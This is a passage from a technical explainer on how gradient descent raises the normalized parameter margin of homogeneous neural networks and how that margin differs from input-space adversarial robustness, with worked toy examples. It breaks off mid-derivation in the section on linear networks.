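# Parameter-space margin and input-space robustness in homogeneous neural networks

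## What are the two margins?

In machine learning, the margin measures how safely a classifier gets its training examples right. The idea comes from linear classifiers, which separate two classes of points with a flat boundary, and where the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. Neural networks can have curved boundaries, and researchers use "margin" for several of their properties, which need not agree. The *parameter margin* compares a network's outputs on its training data with the size of its weights, and much of the theory of how gradient descent trains a classifier concerns this quantity. The *input margin* is the distance from a data point to the nearest input that the network would classify differently, which is how far an attacker would have to move that point to fool the network.

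### Classifiers, boundaries and perturbations

The network has a single real-valued output, $f(\theta; x)$, whose sign is the predicted class. The input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the pixel brightnesses of an image, and $\theta$ is the list of all the network's weights, including its additive constants, called biases. Each training example pairs an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. Gradient descent adjusts $\theta$ in small steps that lower a loss, a penalty that shrinks as the outputs agree better with the labels. The predicted class flips at the decision boundary, the set of inputs where $f(\theta; x) = 0$.

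An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$ that moves it across the boundary. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, trace the subject to Szegedy and colleagues, who observed in 2013 that very small input changes can alter the predictions of trained networks. *DeepFool* (2015) reserves the term for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and defines the classifier's robustness at $x$ as the size of that change.

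Which change to an input is smallest depends on the norm, a way to measure the size of a list of numbers. The L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values. The L2, or Euclidean, norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 greyscale image by 0.1, the change measures 0.1 in L-infinity, 2.8 in L2 and 78.4 in L1. Shifting only one pixel by 1 measures 1 in all three.

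Every norm has a dual norm, which gives the most that a linear function can increase when its input changes by a vector of norm 1. For example, the function $3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$ has coefficients $(3, 4)$. If $\delta$ has L-infinity norm 1, the largest increase is 7, at $\delta = (1, 1)$, which is the L1 norm of the coefficients. If $\delta$ has L1 norm 1, the largest increase is 4, at $\delta = (0, 1)$, which is their L-infinity norm. If $\delta$ has L2 norm 1, the largest increase is 5, which is their L2 norm. In general, L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual.

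For fixed weights, a network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs. It depends on the norm used to measure the input change. The networks discussed below are piecewise linear in the input, so the constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient on any piece. If input changes are measured in the L-infinity norm, for example, the dual norm is L1.

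### Homogeneity

The parameter margin makes sense only for networks whose output responds in a regular way to a rescaling of the weights. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call a network homogeneous of order $L$ if

$$f(c\,\theta; x) = c^L f(\theta; x) \quad \text{for all } c > 0, \text{ all } \theta \text{ and all } x.$$

A two-layer network built from ReLU units (a ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise) satisfies this with $L = 2$. Write the network as

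$$f(\theta; x) = \sum_j v_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. Multiplying every weight by $c$ turns the argument of each ReLU into $c\,(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$. Since $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$ for positive $c$, a factor $c$ comes out of the ReLU. The output weight $v_j$ contributes a second factor, and the whole sum grows by $c^2$.

The biases $b_j$ preserve homogeneity here because they are added to $w_j \cdot x$, which scales at the same rate. Biases in a second hidden layer break it. Multiplying all the parameters by $c$ scales that layer's weighted inputs by $c^2$, with one factor from the first layer and one from its own weights, but scales its biases only by $c$. This is why Vardi (2022), in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, counts a feedforward ReLU network as homogeneous only if it has no biases beyond the first hidden layer and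 no skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer and add it back unchanged. Convolutional layers are allowed. Lyu and Li note that, without biases, the order of a fully connected or convolutional ReLU network equals its number of layers.

Those conditions exclude many of the networks people train. *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues, 2022) gives small examples. In a two-layer network with an output bias, the output scales cleanly only if that bias grows by $c^2$ while everything else grows by $c$. Normalization layers, which rescale a layer's signals to a standard size, cancel any rescaling of the weights just before them. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers some of the excluded networks with a weaker condition, near-homogeneity, under which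 the departure from exact scaling grows more slowly than the leading term. Residual networks (image classifiers built around skip connections) meet this condition once their normalization layers are removed, but softmax attention, the core of the transformer, does not. In models that apply the same weights once per step of a sequence, the degree of the output in the weights can vary with the length of the input. *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* (Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi, 2026) analyses linear models of this kind, where no single $L$ fits all the training examples.

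A bias-free $L$-layer network is homogeneous of order $L$ in its weights and order 1 in its input (*Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, 2022). Doubling the brightness of an image therefore doubles the network's output without changing the predicted class. Adding first-layer biases removes the homogeneity in the input but not in the weights. The difference between input and weight homogeneity matters for robustness because an attacker can change the input $x$ but not the parameters $\theta$.

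### Three quantities

The *output margin* of a training example is

$$y_i\, f(\theta; x_i),$$

which is positive exactly when the network classifies the example correctly. With more than two classes, the analogue is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others.

The *parameter margin* of a network of order $L$ takes the worst output margin on the training set and divides it by a power of the Euclidean weight norm:

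$$\gamma_{\text{par}}(\theta) = \frac{\min_i\, y_i f(\theta; x_i)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

Lyu and Li, like most of the literature, call this the normalized margin.

The *input margin* at a point $x$, in whichever norm one has chosen, is

$$\gamma_{\text{in}}(\theta; x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : \operatorname{sign} f(\theta; x + \delta) \neq \operatorname{sign} f(\theta; x)\}.$$

The input margin of a whole training set is the smallest of these values over its examples.

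The output margin takes one evaluation of the network, and the parameter margin takes one evaluation per training example plus the weight norm, but the input margin requires a search over every direction in which $x$ could move. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) warn that output-space and input-space margins are "very different" despite the similar names. They treat the exact input margin of a deep network as intractable, so they replace the network near $x$ with its linear approximation. For a single output, they estimate the distance to the boundary as $|f(\theta; x)|$ divided by the dual norm of the gradient with respect to $x$.

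Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant $c$ multiplies each output margin by $c^L$, so a network can make its output margins arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. The parameter margin stays the same because its numerator and denominator are both multiplied by $c^L$. The input margin also stays the same, because $c^L f(\theta; x)$ has the same sign as $f(\theta; x)$ everywhere and the boundary therefore does not move. Vardi and colleagues note that the robustness of a homogeneous network depends only on the direction of $\theta$. The parameter margin also depends only on this direction, but it is a different function of it than the input margin.

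### A case small enough to compute

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study about the smallest ReLU network that poses the problem. The input is one number, so the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms coincide. There are two training examples, $x = -1$ with label $-1$ and $x = 1$ with label $+1$, and two neurons:

$$f(\theta; x) = \sigma(w_1 x + b_1) - \sigma(w_2 x + b_2).$$

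The output weights are constants, $+1$ and $-1$, so only one layer of weights scales and the order is $L = 1$.

Once gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) fits both points, it ends up in a direction where all four parameters have the same absolute value and only $w_2$ is negative. Take $w_2 = -0.5$ and set the other three to 0.5. At $x = 1$ the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the output is 1. At $x = -1$ the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so the output is $-1$. Both output margins are 1. The weight norm is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.25} = 1$, so the parameter margin is also 1. Between the two data points both neurons are active and the output is $x$, so the boundary is at 0. Each example is at distance 1 from the boundary, so the input margin is 1 too.

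Three equal numbers don't illustrate much, so the table also includes the same network with its weights multiplied by ten and two networks whose parameter vectors point in other directions. When both neurons are active at the boundary, it lies at $(b_2 - b_1)/(w_1 - w_2)$. In the bias-free network, the boundary lies at 0, where both neurons switch between active and inactive.

| Network | Weights $(w_1, b_1, w_2, b_2)$ | Smallest output margin | Weight norm | Parameter margin | Boundary | Input margin |
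|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced, times ten | (5, 5, −5, 5) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bias-free | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Lopsided | (0.5, 0.5, −1, 0) | 1 | 1.22 | 0.82 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

The lopsided network combines the first neuron of the balanced network with the second neuron of the bias-free one. It classifies both examples correctly with an output margin of 1. But its output rises from $-1$ at a slope of 1.5, which is also its Lipschitz constant, so it reaches zero after two thirds of a unit. The lopsided network therefore has a larger parameter margin than the bias-free network but a smaller input margin.

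### What the parameter margin does not measure

The parameter margin is not a distance in input space. The balanced and bias-free networks have the same decision boundary and give the same output at every point between the two examples, but their parameter margins are 1 and 0.71. The margins differ only because the networks use different weights to produce those outputs.

The parameter margin also differs from the smallest change to the *weights* that flips a prediction, although its other common name, "margin in parameter space", suggests they are the same. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, study this smallest change because compressing a network perturbs its weights and may change its predictions. They bound it from below using the output margin and a Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights, with the input held fixed. In the balanced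 network, subtracting 0.25 from $w_1$ and $b_1$ and adding 0.25 to $w_2$ and $b_2$ brings the output at $x = 1$ to zero. That change has norm 0.5, the smallest possible, while the parameter margin is 1. In the version with weights ten times as large, the required change is 5 and the parameter margin is still 1.

The parameter margin measures how small a weight vector can be, in a given direction, while still giving every training example an output margin of at least 1. Rescaling $\theta$ so that the smallest output margin on the training set is exactly 1 gives a weight norm of $\gamma_{\text{par}}^{-1/L}$, as Lyu and Li show, so a larger parameter margin means a smaller norm. This measure depends only on the training inputs, while an adversarial perturbation produces an input outside the training set.

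Lyu and Li proved that gradient descent on a homogeneous network tends to raise the parameter margin once the network fits its training data. In the toy case, moving from the bias-free network to the lopsided one raises the parameter margin from 0.71 to 0.82 but brings the boundary closer to one of the examples. Moving to the balanced network raises the margin to 1, the largest value possible in this case, and returns the boundary to the middle. A network with thousands of inputs and many neurons has far more ways to fit the data with small weights, and the definitions alone do not settle whether raising its parameter margin moves the decision boundary away from the data.

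## What does gradient descent maximize in a homogeneous network?

Soudry and colleagues found in 2018 that when gradient descent minimizes the logistic loss of a linear classifier, and a flat boundary can separate the two classes, the weight vector grows without limit. Its direction converges to the one whose boundary is as far as possible, in L2 distance, from the nearest training point. Lyu and Li proved a counterpart for homogeneous networks, with the parameter margin in place of the distance to the boundary.

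### Assumptions

Write $q_i(\theta) = y_i f(\theta; x_i)$ for the output margin of training example $i$, and $q_{\min}$ for the smallest of the $N$ output margins. Under the exponential loss, the training loss is

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-q_i(\theta)}.$$

The theorem assumes, first, that the network is homogeneous of some order $L$. It also assumes a loss with an exponential tail. The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-q})$, qualifies because it almost equals $e^{-q}$ when $q$ is large, and so does cross-entropy, the usual loss for more than two classes. Finally, there must be a time $t_0$ at which the training loss is below a threshold, which is 1 for the exponential loss. Every term of the sum is positive, so $R < 1$ implies $e^{-q_i} < 1$, and hence $q_i > 0$, for every example. In other words, the network already classifies all its training data correctly at $t_0$. How training gets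 that far is outside the theorem. (There is also a technical condition that makes the chain rule valid at kinks like the ReLU's, which almost every network satisfies.)

Because the loss has an exponential tail, the weights keep changing after $t_0$. Once every output margin is positive, multiplying all the weights by a constant above 1 lowers the loss further, so no finite weight vector minimizes it. As Schechtman and Schreuder (2025) point out in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, the loss can approach zero only if the weight norm goes to infinity. The remaining question is which direction the weights grow in.

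### The smoothed margin

The parameter margin is awkward to follow through training because it contains a minimum over examples, and over short intervals it can fall as well as rise. Lyu and Li therefore track a smoothed version,

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\log(1/R(\theta))}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

The loss $R$ lies between $e^{-q_{\min}}$ and $N e^{-q_{\min}}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\gamma_{\text{par}}(\theta) - \frac{\log N}{\|\theta\|^L} \;\le\; \tilde\gamma(\theta) \;\le\; \gamma_{\text{par}}(\theta),$$

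so the two quantities merge as the weights grow. For the balanced two-neuron network of the previous section, whose parameter margin is 1 at every scale, the loss at the original scale is $2e^{-1} \approx 0.74$ and the smoothed margin is only 0.31. With weights ten times as large the smoothed margin is 0.93, and with weights a hundred times as large it is 0.993.

Lyu and Li prove that, under gradient flow, the smoothed margin never decreases after $t_0$ and strictly increases whenever the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ is changing. The loss goes to zero and the weight norm to infinity, so the parameter margin converges to the same limit as the smoothed margin.

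### Why it cannot fall

Under gradient flow the weights move with velocity

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla R(\theta) = \sum_i e^{-q_i}\, \nabla q_i(\theta),$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Split this velocity into a radial part of size $a$, which lengthens $\theta$, and a tangential part of size $b$, which turns it. The two parts are perpendicular, and the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed:

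$$-\frac{dR}{dt} = a^2 + b^2.$$

Homogeneity comes in through Euler's theorem. Differentiating $q_i(c\theta) = c^L q_i(\theta)$ with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives $\nabla q_i(\theta) \cdot \theta = L\, q_i(\theta)$. With $\rho = \|\theta\|$, the radial speed therefore satisfies

$$\rho\, a = \theta \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt} = L \sum_i e^{-q_i} q_i \;\ge\; L\, q_{\min} R \;\ge\; L\, R \log(1/R).$$

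The last step holds because $e^{-q_{\min}} \le R$. Since $R$ is below 1, the right-hand side is positive, so the weight norm grows at every moment after $t_0$.

Now take the logarithm of the smoothed margin, which is $\log\log(1/R) - L\log\rho$, and differentiate it:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma = \frac{a^2 + b^2}{R\log(1/R)} - \frac{L a}{\rho} \;\ge\; \frac{L(a^2+b^2)}{\rho\, a} - \frac{La}{\rho} = \frac{L\, b^2}{\rho\, a} \;\ge\; 0.$$

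The falling loss raises the smoothed margin, while the growing weight norm lowers it. By Euler's theorem, the loss reduction from radial motion alone is at least enough to offset the norm growth, and any change in the weight vector's direction increases the margin further.

The training inputs enter this argument only through the functions $q_i$. No step uses a norm on the input space, a gradient with respect to $x$, or the network's output outside the training set. The argument would work for any $N$ homogeneous functions of $\theta$, even if they did not come from a classifier. Schechtman and Schreuder set up their version of the theorem for general functions of the weights, with a network's signed outputs on a dataset as the main example. Lyu and Li report an experiment in which longer training improved L2 robustness, but the proof does not imply this result.

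### How slowly the weights grow

The same inequalities determine the speed of training. Since $\log(1/R) = \tilde\gamma \rho^L$ and $\tilde\gamma$ stays between two positive constants, the norm is proportional to $(\log(1/R))^{1/L}$ up to a constant factor. Lyu and Li obtain

$$R(\theta(t)) = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{t\,(\log t)^{2 - 2/L}}\right), \qquad \|\theta(t)\| = \Theta\!\left((\log t)^{1/L}\right),$$

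where $\Theta$ means that the expression is the right size up to constant factors. For $L = 1$ these are the known rates for linear classifiers. For a two-layer network, doubling the norm takes a fourfold increase in $\log t$, for example from $t = 10^3$ to $t = 10^{12}$.

This slowness shows up in practice. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST images of handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate, the parameter margin kept rising after the network had fitted the data, but it was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the training set. When they raised the learning rate as the loss shrank, the loss fell below $10^{-800}$ and the parameter margin reached about 0.0012. The parameter margin also rose in a network with biases, which the theorem does not cover.

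### The max-margin problem

A quantity can rise forever and still level off below its maximum. To describe where the parameter margin ends up, Lyu and Li compare the limit with the solution of the max-margin problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_i(\theta) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

This problem is equivalent to maximizing the parameter margin. By the rescaling rule from the previous section, the smallest weight norm that meets the constraints in any direction that classifies the training data correctly is $\gamma_{\text{par}}^{-1/L}$. This norm shrinks as the margin grows, so the direction with the largest margin is also the one that needs the smallest norm.

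The second half of the theorem is that any direction to which the weights keep returning is the direction of a KKT point of this problem. A KKT point is a weight vector $\theta$ that satisfies the constraints and for which there are multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ with

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla q_i(\theta), \qquad \lambda_i = 0 \text{ unless } q_i(\theta) = 1.$$

The proof above shows why training leads to such points. For each unit increase in $\log\rho$, $\log\tilde\gamma$ rises by at least $L(b/a)^2$. Since $\tilde\gamma$ is bounded above and $\log\rho$ goes to infinity, $b/a$ must come arbitrarily close to zero at some times. At those times the velocity is nearly parallel to $\theta$, so $\theta$ is nearly a multiple of $\sum_i e^{-q_i}\nabla q_i$. This sum has the KKT form, with multipliers proportional to $e^{-q_i}$. As the weights grow, any example whose output margin stays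 above the minimum by a fixed proportion loses its share of the sum exponentially fast, so in the limit only the examples that attain the margin contribute to the sum.

For a two-layer ReLU network the conditions become quite concrete. Append a constant 1 to each input, so that $\tilde x_i = (x_i, 1)$, and let $\tilde w_j = (w_j, b_j)$ hold the incoming weights and bias of neuron $j$. At a KKT point,

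$$\tilde w_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij}\, \tilde x_i, \qquad v_j = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \sigma(\tilde w_j \cdot \tilde x_i).$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if example $i$ activates neuron $j$ and 0 if it does not. If the example puts the neuron exactly at its kink, $s_{ij}$ may take any value between 0 and 1. Each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of only those training inputs that attain the margin and either activate the neuron or put it at its kink. All neurons share the same multipliers $\lambda_i$. Taking the inner product of the first equation with $\tilde w_j$ and using the second gives $\|\tilde w_j\|^2 = v_j^2$, so a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norm.

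The balanced network passes this test. Its output weights are fixed, so only the first equation applies. Its neurons are $(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5 \cdot (1, 1)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5) = 0.5 \cdot (-1, 1)$, each a multiple of the one training input that activates it, with both multipliers equal to 0.5. The bias-free and lopsided networks fail because each has a neuron with zero bias, which is not a multiple of either training input. Smorodinsky and colleagues checked the parameter space case by case and found that only the balanced direction satisfies the KKT conditions, so they know gradient flow ends up there.

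Lyu and Li show in a corollary that the limit does maximize one distance. Let $\bar\theta$ be the limiting direction, and replace each training input $x_i$ with the gradient of $f(\bar\theta; x_i)$ with respect to the weights. Then $\bar\theta$ is the max-margin direction for a linear classifier of these gradient vectors. The distance it maximizes is from a flat boundary to the nearest gradient vector, in a space with one dimension per weight. The result does not limit how far a small change to an input can move its gradient vector.

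### Does the direction settle?

Lyu and Li's theorem describes directions to which the weights keep returning. It does not guarantee that the weights converge to a single direction, and for some smooth homogeneous functions they do not. Lyu and Li construct an example from the "Mexican hat", a function with a ring-shaped valley. In their example, the direction of gradient flow circles forever.

*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) rules this out for ordinary networks. The paper assumes that the network is "definable", a condition from mathematical logic that excludes endless oscillation. Any function built by composing finitely many polynomials, exponentials and maxima is definable, which covers networks with ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers. Under this assumption, the path that $\theta/\|\theta\|$ traces on the unit sphere has finite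 length, so the direction converges. The proof bounds the remaining length of the path by a function of the remaining increase in the smoothed margin, and this function goes to zero as the remaining increase does.

It follows that every example's output margin divided by $\|\theta\|^L$ also converges, as does the output at any other input when rescaled the same way. The predicted class therefore eventually stops changing wherever the limiting output is not zero. Ji and Telgarsky worried that properties such as adversarial stability might never settle if the prediction surface kept changing. Their result means that the decision boundary converges, but its limit could be close to the data.

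In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, the rescaled output margins levelled off for a version of the image classifier AlexNet with its biases removed. The margins also levelled off for an unmodified DenseNet, which the theorem doesn't cover because of its skip connections and biases.

These results are for gradient flow, but real training takes steps of finite size. Lyu and Li also have a version for gradient descent, but it requires the output to be twice continuously differentiable in the weights, a condition ReLU networks don't meet. Schechtman and Schreuder show that the direction of the weights approaches the set of KKT points when ReLU networks are trained with a constant step size by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random batch of examples. They need a stronger assumption, that the parameter margin stays above a positive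 constant from some point on, whereas Lyu and Li need only a low enough loss at one moment. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves convergence to KKT points under steepest descent in any norm, with that norm replacing the Euclidean one in the max-margin problem. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same framework to those two optimizers.

### KKT points that are not maxima

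The word "maximizes" in Lyu and Li's title overstates their result, which is convergence to a KKT point of the max-margin problem. Every solution of that problem satisfies the KKT conditions, but a point that satisfies them is guaranteed to be a solution only in special cases, such as linear models. Similarly, a point where a function's gradient is zero could be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. Lyu and Li acknowledge this and call KKT convergence "perhaps the best we can hope for" without further assumptions.

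Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) show in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* how large the shortfall can be. One of their examples has two inputs, $(1, \tfrac14)$ and $(-1, \tfrac14)$, both labelled $+1$, and a network with two ReLU neurons and no biases. Suppose that at the start both inputs activate the first neuron, neither activates the second, and the first neuron's output weight is positive. The loss then has zero gradient with respect to the second neuron's weights, so they never change. The first neuron alone has to fit both inputs, which point in nearly opposite directions, and its weight vector ends up pointing along the vertical axis, the component they share.

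The KKT point in this direction has $w_1 = (0, 2)$, $v_1 = 2$ and a second neuron of zero, with a squared weight norm of 8. It is not even a local optimum. For any small $\varepsilon > 0$, the weights

$$w_1 = (\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2},\, 2 - 2\varepsilon), \quad v_1 = 2, \quad w_2 = (-\sqrt{2\varepsilon},\, 0), \quad v_2 = \sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

still give both examples an output margin of exactly 1, and their squared norm is $8 - 4\varepsilon + \tfrac{17}{4}\varepsilon^2$. The first neuron can shrink because the second takes over part of one example. The global optimum gives each neuron one input to point at, and its squared norm is $16/\sqrt{17} \approx 3.88$.

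The parameter margin here is 1 divided by the squared norm. The table also gives the L2 input margin, counting an output of zero as a change of class.

| Network | Squared weight norm | Parameter margin | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| KKT point that gradient flow reaches | 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Nearby weights, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 7.64 | 0.131 | 0.28 |
| Global optimum | 3.88 | 0.258 | 1.03 |

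In this example both margins improve together, but gradient flow misses most of the available improvement in each. The shortfall can be much larger. For inputs $(\pm 1, h)$ with a small height $h$, the parameter margin at the KKT point is $h/2$, while the best possible value stays near 0.25, which is 50 times larger when $h = 0.01$.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro note that the starting condition holds with constant probability under standard random initialization. With rotationally symmetric random weights and $h = \tfrac14$, that probability is only about 0.6 percent, counting either neuron as the inactive one. A network with many neurons is also likely to start with some that respond to each input separately. The example is better read as a limit on what anyone can prove from the KKT conditions than as a prediction about large networks.

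This can also happen when every neuron is active. In another construction, the inputs are the four unit vectors $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(-1,0)$, all labelled $+1$, and each of four neurons points at a different input. The squared norm is 8, and each neuron is exactly at its kink for the two inputs perpendicular to it. If all four neurons tilt slightly in the same rotational direction, each also responds a little to a neighbour's input, so all four can be shorter without reducing the margin.

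The positive results depend heavily on the architecture. For fully connected linear networks of any depth, gradient flow reaches a global optimum. For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, the KKT point is a local optimum if no neuron's input is exactly zero on any training example, but it may not be a global one. This local guarantee fails for convolutional networks, which share weights between positions.

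Ji and Telgarsky come closer to a global guarantee for two-layer networks with squared ReLU units. If, at some time in training, the neurons' directions are within $\varepsilon$ of their final values and every possible direction is within $\varepsilon$ of some neuron's direction, then the final parameter margin is at most $4\varepsilon$ below the best value that a network of unlimited width could reach. The number of neurons needed to cover every direction grows exponentially with the input dimension.

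### Networks that are only nearly homogeneous

Lyu and Li left biases as an open problem, and Ji and Telgarsky did the same for skip connections. Cai and colleagues handle both with their near-homogeneity condition, which relaxes Euler's theorem: $\nabla f(\theta; x) \cdot \theta$ may differ from $L f(\theta; x)$ by an error that grows no faster than $\|\theta\|^{L-1}$. Their modified margin subtracts an allowance for this error:

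$$\frac{\log(1/R(\theta)) - p(\|\theta\|)}{\|\theta\|^L},$$

where $p$ is a polynomial of degree at most $L - 1$ that depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity.

The starting condition is therefore stricter. At some time the loss must satisfy $R(\theta) < e^{-p(\|\theta\|)}$, which reduces to Lyu and Li's $R < 1$ when the network is exactly homogeneous and $p = 0$. The larger the weights are, the lower the loss has to be. From then on the modified margin rises, the norm again grows as $(\log t)^{1/L}$, and the direction converges. Cai and colleagues show that weights satisfying this condition exist for any nearly homogeneous network whose leading part can separate the data. Their only proof that training reaches such weights is for a two-layer network with skip connections that starts from zero on symmetric, linearly separable data.

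To show that the limit is a KKT point, they also assume that the output is continuously differentiable in the weights. This excludes ReLU networks but allows smooth activations such as GELU. The corresponding results for gradient descent hold for any fixed step size, provided the network is twice differentiable and the loss first falls below a threshold that shrinks as the step size grows.

The max-margin problem itself also changes. Its constraints apply to the "homogenization" of the network,

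$$f_H(\theta; x) = \lim_{r \to \infty} \frac{f(r\theta; x)}{r^L},$$

which keeps only the terms of highest order in the weights. In their two-layer example, the skip connections contribute terms of order 1 and the ReLU-like units terms of order 2, so $f_H$ is the same network with its skip connections deleted. The KKT conditions describe the weights of that simplified network. The trained network approaches it slowly, because terms one order below the leading one shrink relative to it only as $1/\|\theta\|$, or $(\log t)^{-1/L}$.

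## When are the two margins equal, and why are they treated as one?

The parameter margin equals the L2 input margin in a linear classifier without a bias. In deeper fully connected linear networks, training makes the two margins proportional, with a factor that depends only on the depth. ReLU networks have no such fixed factor, but much of the language researchers use for them comes from the linear case.

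### Linear classifiers

Let $f(w; x) = w \cdot x$. Multiplying $w$ by $c$ multiplies the output by $c$, so the order is $L = 1$ and the parameter margin is the smallest value of $y_i\, w \cdot x_i / \|w\|_2$ on the training set.

To find the input margin, suppose that a change $\delta$ moves a correctly classified input $x$ onto the boundary. Then $w \cdot (x + \delta) = 0$, so $w \cdot \delta = -w \cdot x$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, which gives

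$$|w \cdot x| = |w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_2\, \|\delta\|_2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \ge \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{y\, w \cdot x}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The change $\delta = -(w \cdot x)\, w / \|w\|_2^2$ moves $x$ straight to the boundary and has this length, so the distance from $x$ to the boundary is $y\, w \cdot x / \|w\|_2$. The smallest such distance on the training set is both the input margin and the parameter margin.

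For any other norm on the input, the same argument works with the dual norm, because $|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_* \|\delta\|$ and some $\delta$ attains equality. The distance becomes

$$\gamma_{\text{in}}(w; x) = \frac{y\, w \cdot x}{\|w\|_*}.$$

The parameter margin still divides by the Euclidean norm, so the equality holds only for L2 perturbations. If a linear classifier of 784-pixel images has weights that all share the same absolute value, its L1 weight norm is 28 times its L2 weight norm, so its L-infinity input margin is only 1/28 of its parameter margin. If just one weight is nonzero, the two margins are equal.

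For linear classifiers and separable data, finding the classifier that withstands the largest perturbation of every training example is equivalent to minimizing the dual norm of $w$ while keeping every output margin at least 1. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) builds on this result and credits it to Ben-Tal and colleagues. With the L2 norm, this minimization is the max-margin problem, and its solution is the support vector machine, which puts a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of this solution, so ordinary training finds the linear classifier with the largest L2 input margin without adversarial examples.

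Faghri and colleagues show that other optimizers maximize different input margins in linear classifiers. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximizes the L-infinity input margin, and sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, maximizes the L1 input margin. On synthetic data, the differences in robustness between the methods grew with the number of weights per training example.

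A trainable bias makes the two margins unequal even here. The distance from $x$ to the boundary $w \cdot x + b = 0$ is $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$, but the parameter margin divides by $\sqrt{\|w\|_2^2 + b^2}$ because the bias is also a parameter. Suppose the training set is $(3, 1)$ with label $+1$ and $(1, -1)$ with label $-1$. The most robust boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the points. Its input margin is 1.41 and its parameter margin is 0.82. The largest possible parameter margin is 1.10, at $w = (\tfrac16, \tfrac56)$ and $b = -\tfrac13$, but the input margin there is only 1.18. Gradient descent on both $w$ and $b$ converges to this less robust boundary.

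Faghri and colleagues suggest handling a bias by appending a constant 1 to every input or by subtracting the mean from the data. Appending the constant makes the theorem apply, but to distances in a space where the attacker can change the constant too. Subtracting the mean works in this example because the points become $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, the best bias is zero, and the same boundary maximizes both margins.

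### Fully connected linear networks

A linear network has several layers of weights but no ReLUs, so it computes

$$f(\theta; x) = W_L \cdots W_2 W_1\, x = \beta \cdot x$$

for some vector $\beta$, the predictor. The input margin depends only on $\beta$, and the previous argument gives its value as the smallest $y_i\, \beta \cdot x_i / \|\beta\|_2$. The parameter margin has the same numerator but divides it by $\|\theta\|^L$. Hence

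$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{in}}}{\gamma_{\text{par}}} = \frac{\|\theta\|^L}{\|\beta\|_2}.$$

This ratio depends on how the layers share the work. To find its smallest value, write $\|W_l\|$ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W_l$. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and an arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean. Together these facts give

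$$\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{L} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \|W_l\|^2 \;\ge\; \Big( \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|W_l\|^2 \Big)^{1/L} \;\ge\; \|\beta\|_2^{2/L}.$$

Both inequalities become equalities when all the layers have the same norm and each layer carries a single signal, in exactly the direction that the next layer picks up. The least squared weight norm that represents $\beta$ is therefore $L \|\beta\|_2^{2/L}$, a formula that Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*. Raising it to the power $L/2$ gives

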